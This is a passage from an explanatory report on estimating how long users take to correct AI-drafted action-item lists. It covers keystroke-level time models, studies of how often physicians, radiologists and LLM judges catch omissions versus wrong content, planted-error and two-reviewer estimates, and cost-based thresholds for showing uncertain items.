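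On these figures, adding an item takes about 15 times as long as deleting one. This ratio will matter for the show threshold, which is the minimum probability of being right that an item needs for the assistant to show it. The 19.3 seconds for adding an item exclude the time the user takes to notice that something is missing. The 6.8 seconds for changing a weekday also exclude checking, which took 44 seconds in the previous section's invented log.

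The total depends on how people add items as well as on how many are missing. Suppose the software has a microphone button that opens a new entry. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) puts typical English speech at up to 190 words a minute. At that rate, dictating a ten-word item takes 3.2 seconds, and the whole addition takes 8.1 seconds (M + P + click + M + 3.2 + M). If the software mishears a name and the user needs another 6.8 seconds to correct it, the correction cancels more than half of the time saved.

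Another option is a "restore" list, where the assistant keeps the items it was unsure about. Opening the list takes 2.5 seconds (M + P + click), and restoring an item takes 1.3 seconds, the same as deleting one. The user also has to read the items on the list.

These options can change which of two assistants leaves less work. The short list in the first section had four right items and lacked two. The long list had all six right items and three wrong ones. Suppose the restore list under the short list contains the five items that only the long list shows. For a user who notices every error, the predicted times are:

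| How the user adds the two missing items | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Typing at 40 words a minute | 53.0 s | 36.3 s |
| Typing at 90 words a minute | 37.0 s | 36.3 s |
| Dictating | 30.6 s | 36.3 s |
| Opening the restore list and reading all of it | 37.5 s | 36.3 s |

The long list is clearly better than the short list for an average typist, barely better for an expert, and worse for someone who dictates. The restore list saves a lot of time compared with slow typing but none compared with the long list, because the user reads the same nine items either way. It saves reading time only for users who leave it closed, and they may never learn what is in it.

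### When saved keystrokes save no time

Adding up times works when people do one thing at a time. Project Ernestine, a study at the American telephone company NYNEX, showed that a simple sum can be far off when people do several things at once. NYNEX was considering new workstations for the staff who handled calls such as collect and calling-card calls. Gray, John and Atwood (1993) estimated that cutting the average call by one second would save the company $3 million a year.

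The new workstation removed at least one keystroke from most kinds of call and filled the screen 0.88 seconds faster. Multiplying the saved keystrokes by 0.28 seconds and adding the time saved by the faster display gives a saving of 4.1 seconds, or 18.6%, per call. The researchers also built GOMS models of 15 kinds of call, using the manufacturer's specifications for the new workstation. These models predicted that it would be 0.63 seconds slower than the old one.

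Meanwhile, NYNEX ran a four-month trial with 48 staff and more than 72,000 calls. Once staff were used to the new workstation, calls on it took 0.65 seconds longer than calls on the old one. Switching would have cost the company almost $2 million a year.

Gray and colleagues used a variant called CPM-GOMS, which allows actions to overlap, to find the critical path, the chain of actions that determines how long the whole task takes. A call handler can press keys while the customer is speaking without lengthening the call, so removing those keystrokes saves no time. For one kind of calling-card call, the new workstation removed two keystrokes from the beginning and added one at the end, where it didn't overlap with anything else, so the call took longer even though staff pressed one key fewer. The first line of information also appeared 0.57 seconds later than on the old workstation. Staff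 needed that line to choose a greeting, so the delay lengthened every call, however fast the rest of the screen filled.

The match between 0.63 and 0.65 seconds makes the models look more precise than they were. For 8 of the 15 kinds of call, the predicted duration was off by more than 20%, and the errors partly cancelled out in the average. The models correctly predicted which workstation would be faster for 12 of the 15.

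Edit distance and other counts of edits have the same weakness as the count of saved keystrokes. Suppose a user replays 30 seconds of a meeting recording to check the deadlines and corrects the list while listening. A draft that needs five fewer edits saves this user no time, because the recording still runs for 30 seconds. A confirmation box before the list goes out adds its full 2.5 seconds, although the edit count stays the same. To convert edits into time, an analyst therefore has to know what else the user is doing while editing.

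Adding up the times of individual actions is less risky when someone reads a written list and then corrects it with a mouse, because most of those actions have to happen one after another. The error can be large when actions overlap. Gray and colleagues added up the action times in one filmed call and got almost 18 seconds, but the call had lasted 13.

### Editing, asking for a fix or starting again

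Someone who finds errors in a list doesn't have to correct them by hand. They can also tell the assistant what to fix, or discard the list and start again. In GOMS terms, these are three methods for reaching the same goal, and each takes a different mix of work:

edit by hand = number of errors × time per fix

ask for a fix = writing the request + waiting + checking the result + fixing what is still wrong

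start again = writing new instructions + waiting + reading the new list + fixing its errors

A user has a list of ten items in which several deadlines are a day too early. Correcting one by hand takes 6.8 seconds, while typing and sending a 50-character request takes about 19.6 seconds. Asking for a fix takes about 61 seconds in total if the assistant needs 5 seconds (an invented figure) and the user then rereads all ten items. Asking is therefore quicker only if at least nine deadlines are wrong. If the software highlights every change and the user needs only one M to check each one, asking is quicker once five deadlines are wrong. However, a user who checks only the highlights will miss any deadline the assistant failed to change.

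Starting again usually takes at least as long as asking for a fix, because the user has to read a completely new list and loses the benefit of having checked the old one. It makes sense if the old list is beyond repair, for example because the user pasted in the wrong transcript. These comparisons suggest three selection rules:

- If the list has a few unrelated errors, edit by hand.
- If it has many errors that one short request can describe, ask for a fix.
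- If most of the list is wrong, start again.

People may not switch methods exactly when it would save them time. Each of Card's participants had a favourite way of getting to the next line that needed a change, and this alone predicted about 68% of their choices. Adding one to three rules, mostly about how far away the line was, raised this to about 90%. One method was to step down the text line by line. On a fast screen, two participants switched to another method when the next change was at least five lines away, and a third switched at ten lines. On a slow terminal, where each step took longer, both people Card tested switched at three lines. A slow assistant should likewise make people edit more by hand, though some will probably still ask it to fix a single typo out of habit.

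A study of food diaries partly tests these rules. In *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people corrected meal records with typical errors of photo-based AI, such as almond milk logged as dairy milk. For five meals, they searched a food database and edited the entries themselves. For another five, they told an AI system what to change by typing, speaking or choosing from suggestions, then checked the new record.

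| Average for five meals | Editing by hand | Asking the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 43.7 | 21.4 | −51.1% |
| Time | 318 s | 251 s | −21.0% |

Asking the AI halved the clicks but saved only a fifth of the time, so a count of clicks would have exaggerated the time saved. The average time per click rose from 7.3 to 11.8 seconds. This fits the formulas above, in which asking replaces many small actions with writing, waiting and checking, though the recordings don't show how long each of these took. Participants also found asking less demanding, which the time alone would only partly reflect. Their median workload rating was 36 out of 100, compared with 55 for editing by hand, and 27 of the 30 preferred asking.

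Asking the assistant to correct a food record can replace several linked edits, because changing one food can also change its portion size, weight and nutrients. An action item has fewer connected parts, so there probably need to be more corrections before asking is faster than editing by hand.

The study tested how long the methods take, but not how people choose between them, because the researchers assigned the method for each meal. Nobody could choose to start again. Everyone edited by hand first, so practice or tiredness may have influenced the comparison, and the two methods used different apps. Participants also saw a card describing the food and how it had been prepared, so they hardly had to look for errors, as with Card's red marks. They did still have to judge the portion size from the photograph.

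The AI system's suggestions resembled a restore list, and some were foods the record might have left out. Of the 30 participants, 22 rated the suggestions helpful. Liu and colleagues didn't test the suggestions separately, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from them.

### The time it takes to review suggestions

Choosing from suggestions also takes time, which Cai and colleagues measured with SpeakFaster, a system for people who have great difficulty typing. A user who wants to write "I saw him play in the bedroom" types only the first letter of each word, "ishpitb". A language model then offers up to five full phrases. If none is right, the user can spell out a word or replace a wrong one.

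Nineteen people without disabilities tried the system on a phone. They made far fewer keystrokes than with an ordinary predictive keyboard, but reviewing the phrase options took three to six times as long as the average interval between keystrokes. Selecting a phrase of one or two words took about 2 seconds, and selecting a phrase of eight or more words took over twice as long. Participants were 13% faster than with the ordinary keyboard when copying prepared text and 10% slower when writing their own replies, though both averages are uncertain. The extra steps took about 1.7 seconds per word but saved only 1.4 seconds of typing.

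Two men with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis, also used the system, typing by looking at letters on a screen. For the one who took part in the laboratory study, each keystroke took 3.5 to 5 seconds. SpeakFaster saved him 11 seconds of typing per word but added about 5 seconds of other work. The two men wrote 29% to 60% faster than with their usual keyboards.

Whether suggestions save time therefore depends on how long each user would take without them. The experiment also supports assigning more time to longer items, since a single M for each suggestion would miss the extra time that longer phrases take. The model in SpeakFaster is old, and a current one would probably offer the right phrase more often, so users would do less spelling and replacing, but they would still have to read the options. These users also knew what they wanted to say and only had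 to recognise it. Someone reviewing an action item has to decide whether it matches what people agreed in a meeting, which is often harder.

### Hard judgements and the yellow pad

The physical part of these predictions is fairly accurate, even for new devices. Lane, Tahmid and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Viability of Additive Models to Predict Task Completion Time*, added up published times for small movements to predict how long people would take to use menus and move objects in augmented reality. Several of their models came within 20% of the real times, the usual margin for GOMS. They deliberately left out perception and thinking, which are much harder to predict.

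An M covers only routine thinking, and Kieras explicitly excludes long problem-solving and "racking the brain". Recognising that "send Marta the budget" is on the list twice might take one M, but deciding whether "I could have a look at the budget" was a promise may require reading a page of the transcript and thinking about who said it and why. Adding more Ms doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst has no way of knowing how many are right.

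The user's experience also makes a large difference. In Kieras's example of dragging a file to the trash, a newcomer pauses to think seven times and an experienced user twice, so the newcomer takes about twice as long. Kieras recommends making an estimate for each group. If the two estimates favour different designs, the KLM can't determine which is better.

The models also assume that people make almost no mistakes of their own. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues criticised them for describing idealised performance, because Card and his colleagues ignored errors, gave participants practice problems and told them how to carry out certain activities. Even the secretary Card studied most closely, an expert typist with two years' experience of the software, made and corrected at least one slip in 25 of the 70 changes he analysed. Those 25 changes took her 24.5 seconds on average, compared with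 11.8 for the rest, and Card left them out when he fitted his models. The average for all 70 changes was 16.3 seconds, so a prediction based only on the flawless ones would be 28% too low.

For tasks that involve difficult thinking, Kieras suggests imagining that the user has already done it and written the results on a yellow pad. The analyst then estimates the time for only the actions needed to enter those results into the computer, and studies the thinking separately. For a list of action items, the pad might contain "delete item 3" and "add: Priya to send Marta the revised budget by Friday". Even without any Ms, the deletion takes 1.3 seconds and an addition of 50 characters takes 15.7 seconds. A better interface can reduce these times, but it can't reduce the thinking time unless it also makes the errors easier to find.

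Researchers can base an experiment on the yellow pad. They give some people a list with every error marked and the correction written beside it, much like Card's memo, and give others the same list unmarked. Both groups correct the list. The difference in time estimates how long it takes to read the list, find the errors and work out the corrections. The comparison is fair only if both groups fix the same errors, so researchers must record which errors each person found as well as how long they took.

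## Measuring which errors people notice and which they miss

A missing item usually takes longer to fix than a wrong one. By the estimates in the previous section, typing in a missing item takes about 19 seconds and deleting a wrong one takes about 1. A missing item may also be harder to notice, because nothing on the page points to it. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), which covers software that drafts notes from medical consultations, suggests that clinicians "may be less likely" to detect what is absent than what is visibly wrong, and gives this as one reason to score such notes mainly by recall.

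The two differences push measured effort in opposite directions:

average measured effort per error = chance that the user notices it × time to fix it

A missing item that every user notices adds 19.3 seconds to the log. If 30% of users notice it, it adds 5.8 seconds on average. If only 5% do, it adds less than a second, which is less than the time added by a wrong item that everybody deletes. Researchers can measure fixing time with a stopwatch or estimate it with a task model, but to measure how often users notice an error, they need a test in which the errors are already known.

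### Why a gap might be harder to see

People and animals learn more easily from something present than from something absent. In *Discrimination Learning with the Distinctive Feature on Positive or Negative Trials*, Jenkins and Sainsbury (1970) trained pigeons with two displays that differed only in one small mark. The birds readily learned to peck at the marked display when the mark meant food, but when its absence meant food, they mostly failed to tell the displays apart. This pattern is usually called the feature-positive effect, and Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) reported a similar difference among students in *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects*. Visual search shows a similar pattern. In *Search Asymmetry* (1985), Treisman and Souther found that people spot a circle with a line through it about equally fast however many plain circles surround it, but take longer to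 find a plain circle the more crossed circles there are.

Those experiments used simple shapes, and research on memory is closer to the problem of a missing action item. A user who reads "Priya to send Marta the revised budget" only has to recognise whether Priya agreed to that. If the item is missing, the user has to recall the promise without a prompt. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had high-school students learn lists of categorised words. Students who saw the category names during the test recalled more words than those who didn't, so some words that seemed forgotten were still in memory and only needed a cue.

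Both lines of research suggest people should overlook missing items more often than wrong ones, but they can't show how large the difference is for real documents. Expertise may reduce the difference. A doctor who reads a reply to a patient with a painful, swollen leg expects a warning about blood clots, and that expectation is a cue to look for one even if the reply doesn't mention clots.

### What people catch

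According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulated exercise, and four of the drafts contained a serious error. One misspelled the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and two lacked an urgent warning. Of those two, one replied to a patient with signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

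At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors. With 20 physicians and two errors of each kind, there were only 40 chances to catch each kind, so a moderate difference between the two catch rates could easily have gone undetected. The ketoacidosis draft also included advice about stomach viruses, which gave physicians something visible to question.

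Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. An edit log would record their changes, but an edit doesn't prove that someone checked the draft properly. The physicians' opinions would not have revealed the problem either, since 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

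Studies of radiology reports used more errors. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave 12 radiologists 100 Chinese reports, half of which contained planted errors. In total, the radiologists caught 89 of 144 omissions (61.8%) and 60 of 96 insertions (62.5%). A reader could detect the omissions from the reports alone. In one of the paper's examples, the findings describe swelling and fluid in the sinuses, but the conclusion reads "Normal study".

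In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested readers on errors that radiologists had made in their daily work. Two of the four radiologists tested caught a larger share of the omissions than of the additions, and the other two did the reverse. One senior radiologist caught 81% of omissions and 53% of additions, and the other caught 66% and 89%. The two readers without medical training did worse on both kinds of error. One of them caught only 6% of omissions but 32% of additions, perhaps because that reader didn't know what a report should contain. The test had only 32 omissions and 19 additions, so none of these differences is precise.

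| Study | Reviewers | Missing content caught | Wrong or added content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | about a quarter to a third | about a quarter to a third |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | 62% | 63% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 radiologists | 56% to 88% | 53% to 89% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2 people without medical training | 6% and 31% | 32% and 32% |

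Fox and colleagues list two more human results, but neither compares the two kinds of error. Two physicians distinguished correct clinical texts from faulty ones with 81% and 69% accuracy, in a dataset where every fault was a wrong statement. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians working without help found 50.4% of the important content missing from medical summaries. They had the source document open and knew they were looking for omissions, so people who are just trying to finish a summary probably notice less.

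The human evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that people miss omissions more often than other errors, but such a difference could still exist for action items. The physicians had a short patient message in front of them, and Zhou and colleagues excluded reports whose errors could be confirmed only by looking at the scans. A list that lacks one promise from an hour-long meeting may still look complete. Until someone tests the same people on both kinds of error in action-item lists, designers should measure both catch rates for their own task rather than assume that one is lower.

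### What AI reviewers catch

Companies also use AI models, called judges, to check AI output. In medicine, a judge reads the transcript of a consultation and the note that another model wrote from it, then flags problems. This is similar to checking a list of action items against a meeting. For their main test, Fox and colleagues built 495 pairs of notes. Each pair had a clean note and a copy with one planted error, which was an omission in 293 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202.

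The judge scored every note, and the researchers measured how often it scored the flawed note below the clean one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 0.50. Eight versions of the judge, which differed in their instructions, answer format and the number of times the model was asked, scored 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Those figures overstate how well the judge would do in practice, where there is no error-free copy of the note to compare with. Given one note at a time, the best of the versions that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect ones, a difference that could be chance. Versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on both accuracy and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the perfect ones. These judges ran on GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched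 off. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can't run without some reasoning, one version flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the perfect ones. That is a real improvement, but the judge still missed most of the incomplete notes, while it flagged 91% of the notes with additions or alterations.

Other tasks show the same gap. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys, which list all the acceptable answers to a question. Models detected extra answers six to seven times as often as omitted ones, but they also reported errors in faultless keys. After subtracting those false alarms, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for extra answers and 9 for omissions, and the uncertainty range for omissions included zero. Most of the paper's experiments use open models that answer in one pass without reasoning.

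Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, made the task even simpler. They gave models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of code changes, along with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, and asked which lines were missing. The best model had an average F1 of 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40% on code. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested reached about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the scores for omissions by 35.7% on average, but a real reviewer couldn't add placeholders without knowing where the gaps are. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to look up relevant text, since a gap contains no text to look up. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

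In radiology, by contrast, all eight models that Zhou and colleagues tested on real errors caught a larger share of omissions than of additions. DeepSeek-R1, the best of them, caught 89% of omissions and 81% of additions. This may be because each abnormality in the findings gives the model something specific to look for in the conclusion, and because the prompt told the models to go through the report sentence by sentence. In a second test, on English reports with planted errors, DeepSeek-R1 instead caught a larger share of additions (16 of 19) than of omissions (10 of 15). This test was too small to be conclusive, but it shows that a catch rate from one set of errors may not hold for another.

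### Checking fact by fact

If reviewers do better when they know what to look for, a list of things to look for should help. Fox and colleagues tested this with a procedure in three steps:

- A model lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note.
- A second model audits the list and grades how serious it would be to lose each fact.
- A judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it, and the software flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

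This procedure replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with closed ones, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and only 2.7% of the clean ones, and each flag identifies the missing fact. Fox and colleagues estimate that about a third of the improvement comes from having the list and the rest from judging each fact separately. In ten cases where the procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician among the paper's authors, who didn't know which verdict was which, sided with the procedure every time.

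A single prompt covering the same steps flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones, at about a tenth of the cost per note. An optimisation program wrote this prompt, which depended on the model's ability to reason. With reasoning switched off, it scored 0.55 on the paired test for omissions, close to guessing.

Even the better of these methods missed more than 60% of the incomplete notes. Both failed when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere, for example when a finding was missing from the examination section but remained in the conclusion. Checking a note against a list of facts from the transcript also does little to expose invented content, because an invented fact is never on the list. In ten pairs where the flawed note contained a fabricated fact, the three-step procedure favored the fabricated version more often than the clean one. A reviewer therefore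 needs two passes, one from the transcript to the output for missing items and one from the output to the transcript for wrong ones.

The flagging rules also need adjusting for each kind of material. On real notes from three commercial products, the three-step procedure flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of notes in which an extensive search had found nothing wrong.

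The same idea could help people by letting them recognize what was said instead of having to recall it. For a meeting, the software could list every passage that sounds like a promise and let the user check each one against the action items. At the previous section's reading and judging time of 3.6 seconds per passage, 12 passages would take about 43 seconds.

*CARE* tested a similar approach, using software to highlight source sentences that seemed important and absent from the summary. Clinicians working alone marked 50.4% of the omissions. With the software they marked 60.3%, a difference that could have been due to chance, and their marks and the highlights together covered 79.0%. The average review took just over 11 minutes either way. An automated check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without the highlights. Highlighting an omission does not ensure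 that people correct it, so a test should count the errors that remain in the final version, not those the software displayed.

### Planting errors on purpose

The most direct way to estimate what reviewers miss is to plant errors, known as seeded errors, and count how many they catch. The researchers then assume that reviewers catch real errors at the same rate:

catch rate = planted errors caught ÷ planted errors

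estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ catch rate

Here is an invented example, in which users correct a few hundred lists of action items:

| | Wrong items | Missing items |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 20 | 20 |
| Planted and caught | 15 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 40% |
| Real errors found | 30 | 12 |
| Estimated real errors | 40 | 30 |
| Estimated real errors that nobody noticed | 10 | 18 |

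The estimate suggests that users overlooked more missing items than wrong ones, although they corrected more than twice as many wrong items. Using one catch rate for both kinds of error would have hidden this. Counting only the logged corrections would also have hidden it, because wrong items would have looked like the main problem.

Twenty planted errors of each kind are too few for a firm conclusion. Catching 8 of 20 planted omissions is consistent with a true catch rate of about 22% to 61%, which implies roughly 20 to 55 real omissions. If users had caught 40 of 100, the estimated number of real omissions would narrow to between 24 and 39. Both estimates account only for uncertainty in the catch rate.

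The estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Obvious errors make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are. For wrong items, researchers can reuse mistakes that the assistant made in other meetings of the same kind. To create an omission, they can delete a correct item, but the rest of the list may still reveal it. If "Priya to send the revised budget" is deleted and "Marta to review Priya's budget" stays, the reader has a clue that something is missing. Fox and colleagues ran into this problem with clinical notes. Of their 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 44% failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or because the note no longer read naturally.

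Planted errors should be rare as well. Shen and colleagues put 64 errors into 100 reports, whereas a check of 800 real reports found 117. People who keep finding errors probably stay more alert than people who rarely see one. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. A test with many planted errors may therefore overestimate how many errors people catch in ordinary use.

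Some outputs should contain no planted errors, so that researchers can measure how often reviewers object to good work. In *RadMatch* (2026), a test of methods for scoring radiology reports, two radiologists read each report without knowing which errors the researchers had planted. They recorded only 3 errors in 32 readings of reports with none planted, and an average of 4.2 per reading of reports with five to seven. The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations they recorded to be insignificant. The full burden of an error depends on how harmful it is, so someone other than the person who planted it should rate the harm.

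Before a list goes out in a live product, the software must undo any planted errors the user missed. Users should know that some lists contain planted errors, although this may make them more careful than usual. The correction effort measured for the assistant shouldn't include time users spend on planted errors, because the assistant didn't make them.

### Two independent reviewers

Researchers can also estimate the number of unnoticed errors without planting any. Two people review the same output separately, and the overlap between their findings indicates how thorough they were. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up again in a second catch.

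Suppose Ana finds 12 errors in a set of lists and Ben finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. Ana found 8 of Ben's 10, which suggests that she catches about 80% of all errors. If her 12 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 15:

estimated total = Ana's errors × Ben's errors ÷ errors both found = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Between them they saw 14 different errors (12 + 10 − 8), so the estimate is that one error escaped both.

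Small changes in the overlap change the estimate noticeably. It would be about 17 with 7 errors in common and about 13 with 9. The estimate also depends on who the reviewers are. In the study by Shen and colleagues, agreement between pairs of readers ranged from almost none beyond chance (0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect) to substantial (0.66).

The calculation assumes that finding an error tells us nothing about whether the other person found it. This is seldom true, because some errors are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose there are really 20 errors. Ten are easy, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching any one of them. Ten are hard, and the chance is 20%. On average:

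| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Found by each reviewer | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Found by both | 8.1 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Found by at least one | 9.9 | 3.6 | 13.5 |

The estimate is 11 × 11 ÷ 8.5, or about 14. It implies that the reviewers overlooked less than one error, when they actually overlooked six or seven. Most of the overlap comes from easy errors, which makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are. For two equally good reviewers, the size of the shortfall follows from the catch rates of the individual errors:

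estimated total ≈ true total × (average catch rate)² ÷ average of the squared catch rates

Here the average catch rate is 0.55 and the average of the squares is 0.425, so the estimate is 20 × 0.3025 ÷ 0.425, or about 14. The estimate matches the true total of 20 only if every error is equally easy to catch. An error that neither reviewer could notice has no effect on the estimate. If five such errors were added to the lists Ana and Ben reviewed, their findings would stay the same and the estimate would still be 15. This matters particularly when training has made an assistant's errors harder to see.

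The figures in *CARE* allow a rough check of the two-reviewer estimate, because the researchers had a full set of omissions to compare it with. Out of every 100 omissions, the software highlighted about 57, the clinicians marked about 60, and together they covered 79, so both found about 38. Treating the software and the clinicians as two reviewers gives an estimate of 57 × 60 ÷ 38, or 90 omissions. That implies 11 were undetected, but the actual number was 21. The clinicians could see the highlights, which probably increased the overlap and lowered the estimate further.

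The estimate can also be too high. If Ana is good at spotting wrong items and Ben at spotting missing ones, they will share few findings even if together they catch most of the errors. The two senior radiologists in the study by Zhou and colleagues differed in roughly this way. Estimating wrong and missing items separately reduces the problem. False findings also inflate the estimate. If two of the errors that only Ana found are matters of taste, her total drops to 10 and the estimate to 12.5. Someone should therefore check the findings against the transcript before counting them.

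The two methods work best together. Researchers can plant errors in some of the lists that both reviewers read, apply the two-reviewer formula to the planted errors alone, and compare the result with the number they planted. If the formula estimates 15 planted errors when there were 20, it probably underestimates the real errors too. How much it underestimates them depends on whether the planted errors were as hard to notice as the real ones.

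## Deciding how many uncertain items to show

Some of the action items an assistant finds are more certain than others. "I'll send Marta the budget by Friday" is almost certainly a promise, while "I could have a look at the budget" may not be. How certain an item should be before the assistant lists it depends on how long the user takes to read, delete and add items.

### The show threshold

Suppose an item has probability p of being right. Let r be the time to read and judge an item, d the time to delete a wrong one, and a the time to add a missing one. For now, assume the user notices every error.

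average cost of showing = r + (1 − p) × d

average cost of withholding = p × a

The user reads every item on the list but deletes only the wrong ones. A withheld item costs nothing if it was wrong, and a if it was right. Showing is cheaper when r + (1 − p)d is less than pa. Collecting the terms that contain p on one side gives the rule:

show the item if p > (r + d) ÷ (a + d)

The fraction on the right is the show threshold. With the keystroke-level estimates of 3.6 seconds for reading, 1.3 for deleting and 19.3 for adding, it is 4.9 ÷ 20.6, or 0.24. The assistant should therefore list even an item that is probably wrong if it has at least about a one-in-four chance of being right. An item with a 30% chance takes the user 4.5 seconds on average if the assistant shows it and 5.8 if it doesn't. For an item with a 10% chance, the figures are 4.8 and 1.9 seconds.

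Suppose the assistant finds ten candidates in a transcript, whose probabilities of being correct are 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1. These add up to 5.75, which is the expected number of correct items. The table shows what happens if the assistant lists only the most likely candidates, with F1 computed from the expected counts.

| Items shown | Expected wrong items | Expected missing items | Correction time | F1 |
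|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.55 | 49.0 s | 0.78 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 43.6 s | 0.80 |
| 7 | 1.90 | 0.65 | 40.2 s | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 0.35 | 38.9 s | 0.79 |
| 9 | 3.35 | 0.10 | 38.7 s | 0.77 |
| 10 | 4.25 | 0 | 41.5 s | 0.73 |

Showing nine items takes the user the least time, as the threshold of 0.24 implies. Going from six items to nine saves 4.9 seconds, or 11%, although F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.77. The times for eight and nine items are almost the same, so a small error in the threshold adds little time.

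Large errors are easy to make, however, because the threshold depends on how each person adds items. An expert typist needs 11.3 seconds to add an item, which gives a threshold of 0.39 and a best list of seven items. Someone who dictates needs 8.1 seconds, which gives a threshold of 0.52 and a best list of five. If reading an item took longer than adding one, the threshold would be above 1 and the assistant should show nothing.

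Right items often need editing too. If each had a wrong weekday that took 6.8 seconds to correct, showing it would save that much less. The threshold would then be 4.9 ÷ (20.6 − 6.8), or 0.36.

### The general rule behind it

The show threshold is a case of cost-sensitive classification, in which a program chooses the label with the lowest expected cost, even if another label is more likely to be right. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the theory and noted that the cost can be wasted time as well as money. In words, his threshold is:

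threshold = extra cost of showing a wrong item ÷ (extra cost of showing a wrong item + extra cost of withholding a right one)

"Extra" means compared with the correct decision about the same item. A wrong item takes the user 4.9 seconds if shown and no time if withheld, so showing it takes 4.9 extra seconds. A right item takes 19.3 seconds if withheld and 3.6 seconds to read if shown, so withholding it takes 15.7 extra seconds. The threshold is 4.9 ÷ (4.9 + 15.7), again 0.24.

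*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) uses a common, shorter form of the formula, which divides the cost of a false positive by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. Using the full 19.3 seconds as the cost of a false negative gives 0.20, which is too low because it treats reading a right item as taking no time. Elkan warns against this kind of mistake, in which different costs are measured from different starting points. In his example, a well-known set of loan data, the cost table lists a cost to the bank of 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one, though the bank's cash is the same in both cases. He advises measuring every outcome from the situation before the decision.

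Reading and typing times can also differ from item to item, so each item then needs its own threshold. A 20-word, 100-character action item takes about 6.0 seconds to read and 33.3 to type, so its threshold is 0.21. The assistant should be slightly more willing to show long items than short ones, provided the user can judge them from memory.

### Why F1 gives a different list

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the threshold with the highest F1 is half of that highest F1. The formula for F1 makes this easy to see:

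F1 = 2 × right items shown ÷ (items shown + all right items)

Adding an item with probability p to the list adds, on average, 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, just as a new exam result raises a student's average only if it is above that average. To maximize F1, an assistant should therefore keep adding items until the next one has a probability below half the current score. In the example, the best F1 is 0.80, so the threshold is 0.40. Adding the candidate with probability 0.40 doesn't change F1, so lists of six and seven items have the same score.

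This argument doesn't use the times for reading, deleting and adding. The factor of one half comes from the formula for F1, and a different formula gives a different threshold. For instance, *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) proposes a score whose best threshold is half the precision.

An F1 threshold also depends on the other candidates. Suppose a vague conversation produces ten candidates, each with a 10% chance of being right. Listing all ten gives an F1 of 0.18, higher than any shorter list. The user then spends 47.7 seconds reading the ten items and deleting nine, whereas typing the right item would have taken 19.3 seconds. F1 led to too few items in the earlier meeting and far too many in this conversation, although each type of correction takes the same time in both.

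Lipton and colleagues proved the general version of this result. If a classifier gives every candidate the same probability, it gets the highest expected F1 by accepting them all, however rare the right ones are. They found the problem in a system that assigned 26,853 subject labels to biomedical articles, and whose score was the average of the F1 scores for each label. If the system had no useful information about a rare label, it could get the best score by applying that label often. They also note that an F1 threshold can never be above 0.5, because F1 can never be above 1. Maximizing F1 therefore can't produce the threshold of 0.52 for the person who dictates, or the higher ones below.

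### Checking the probabilities

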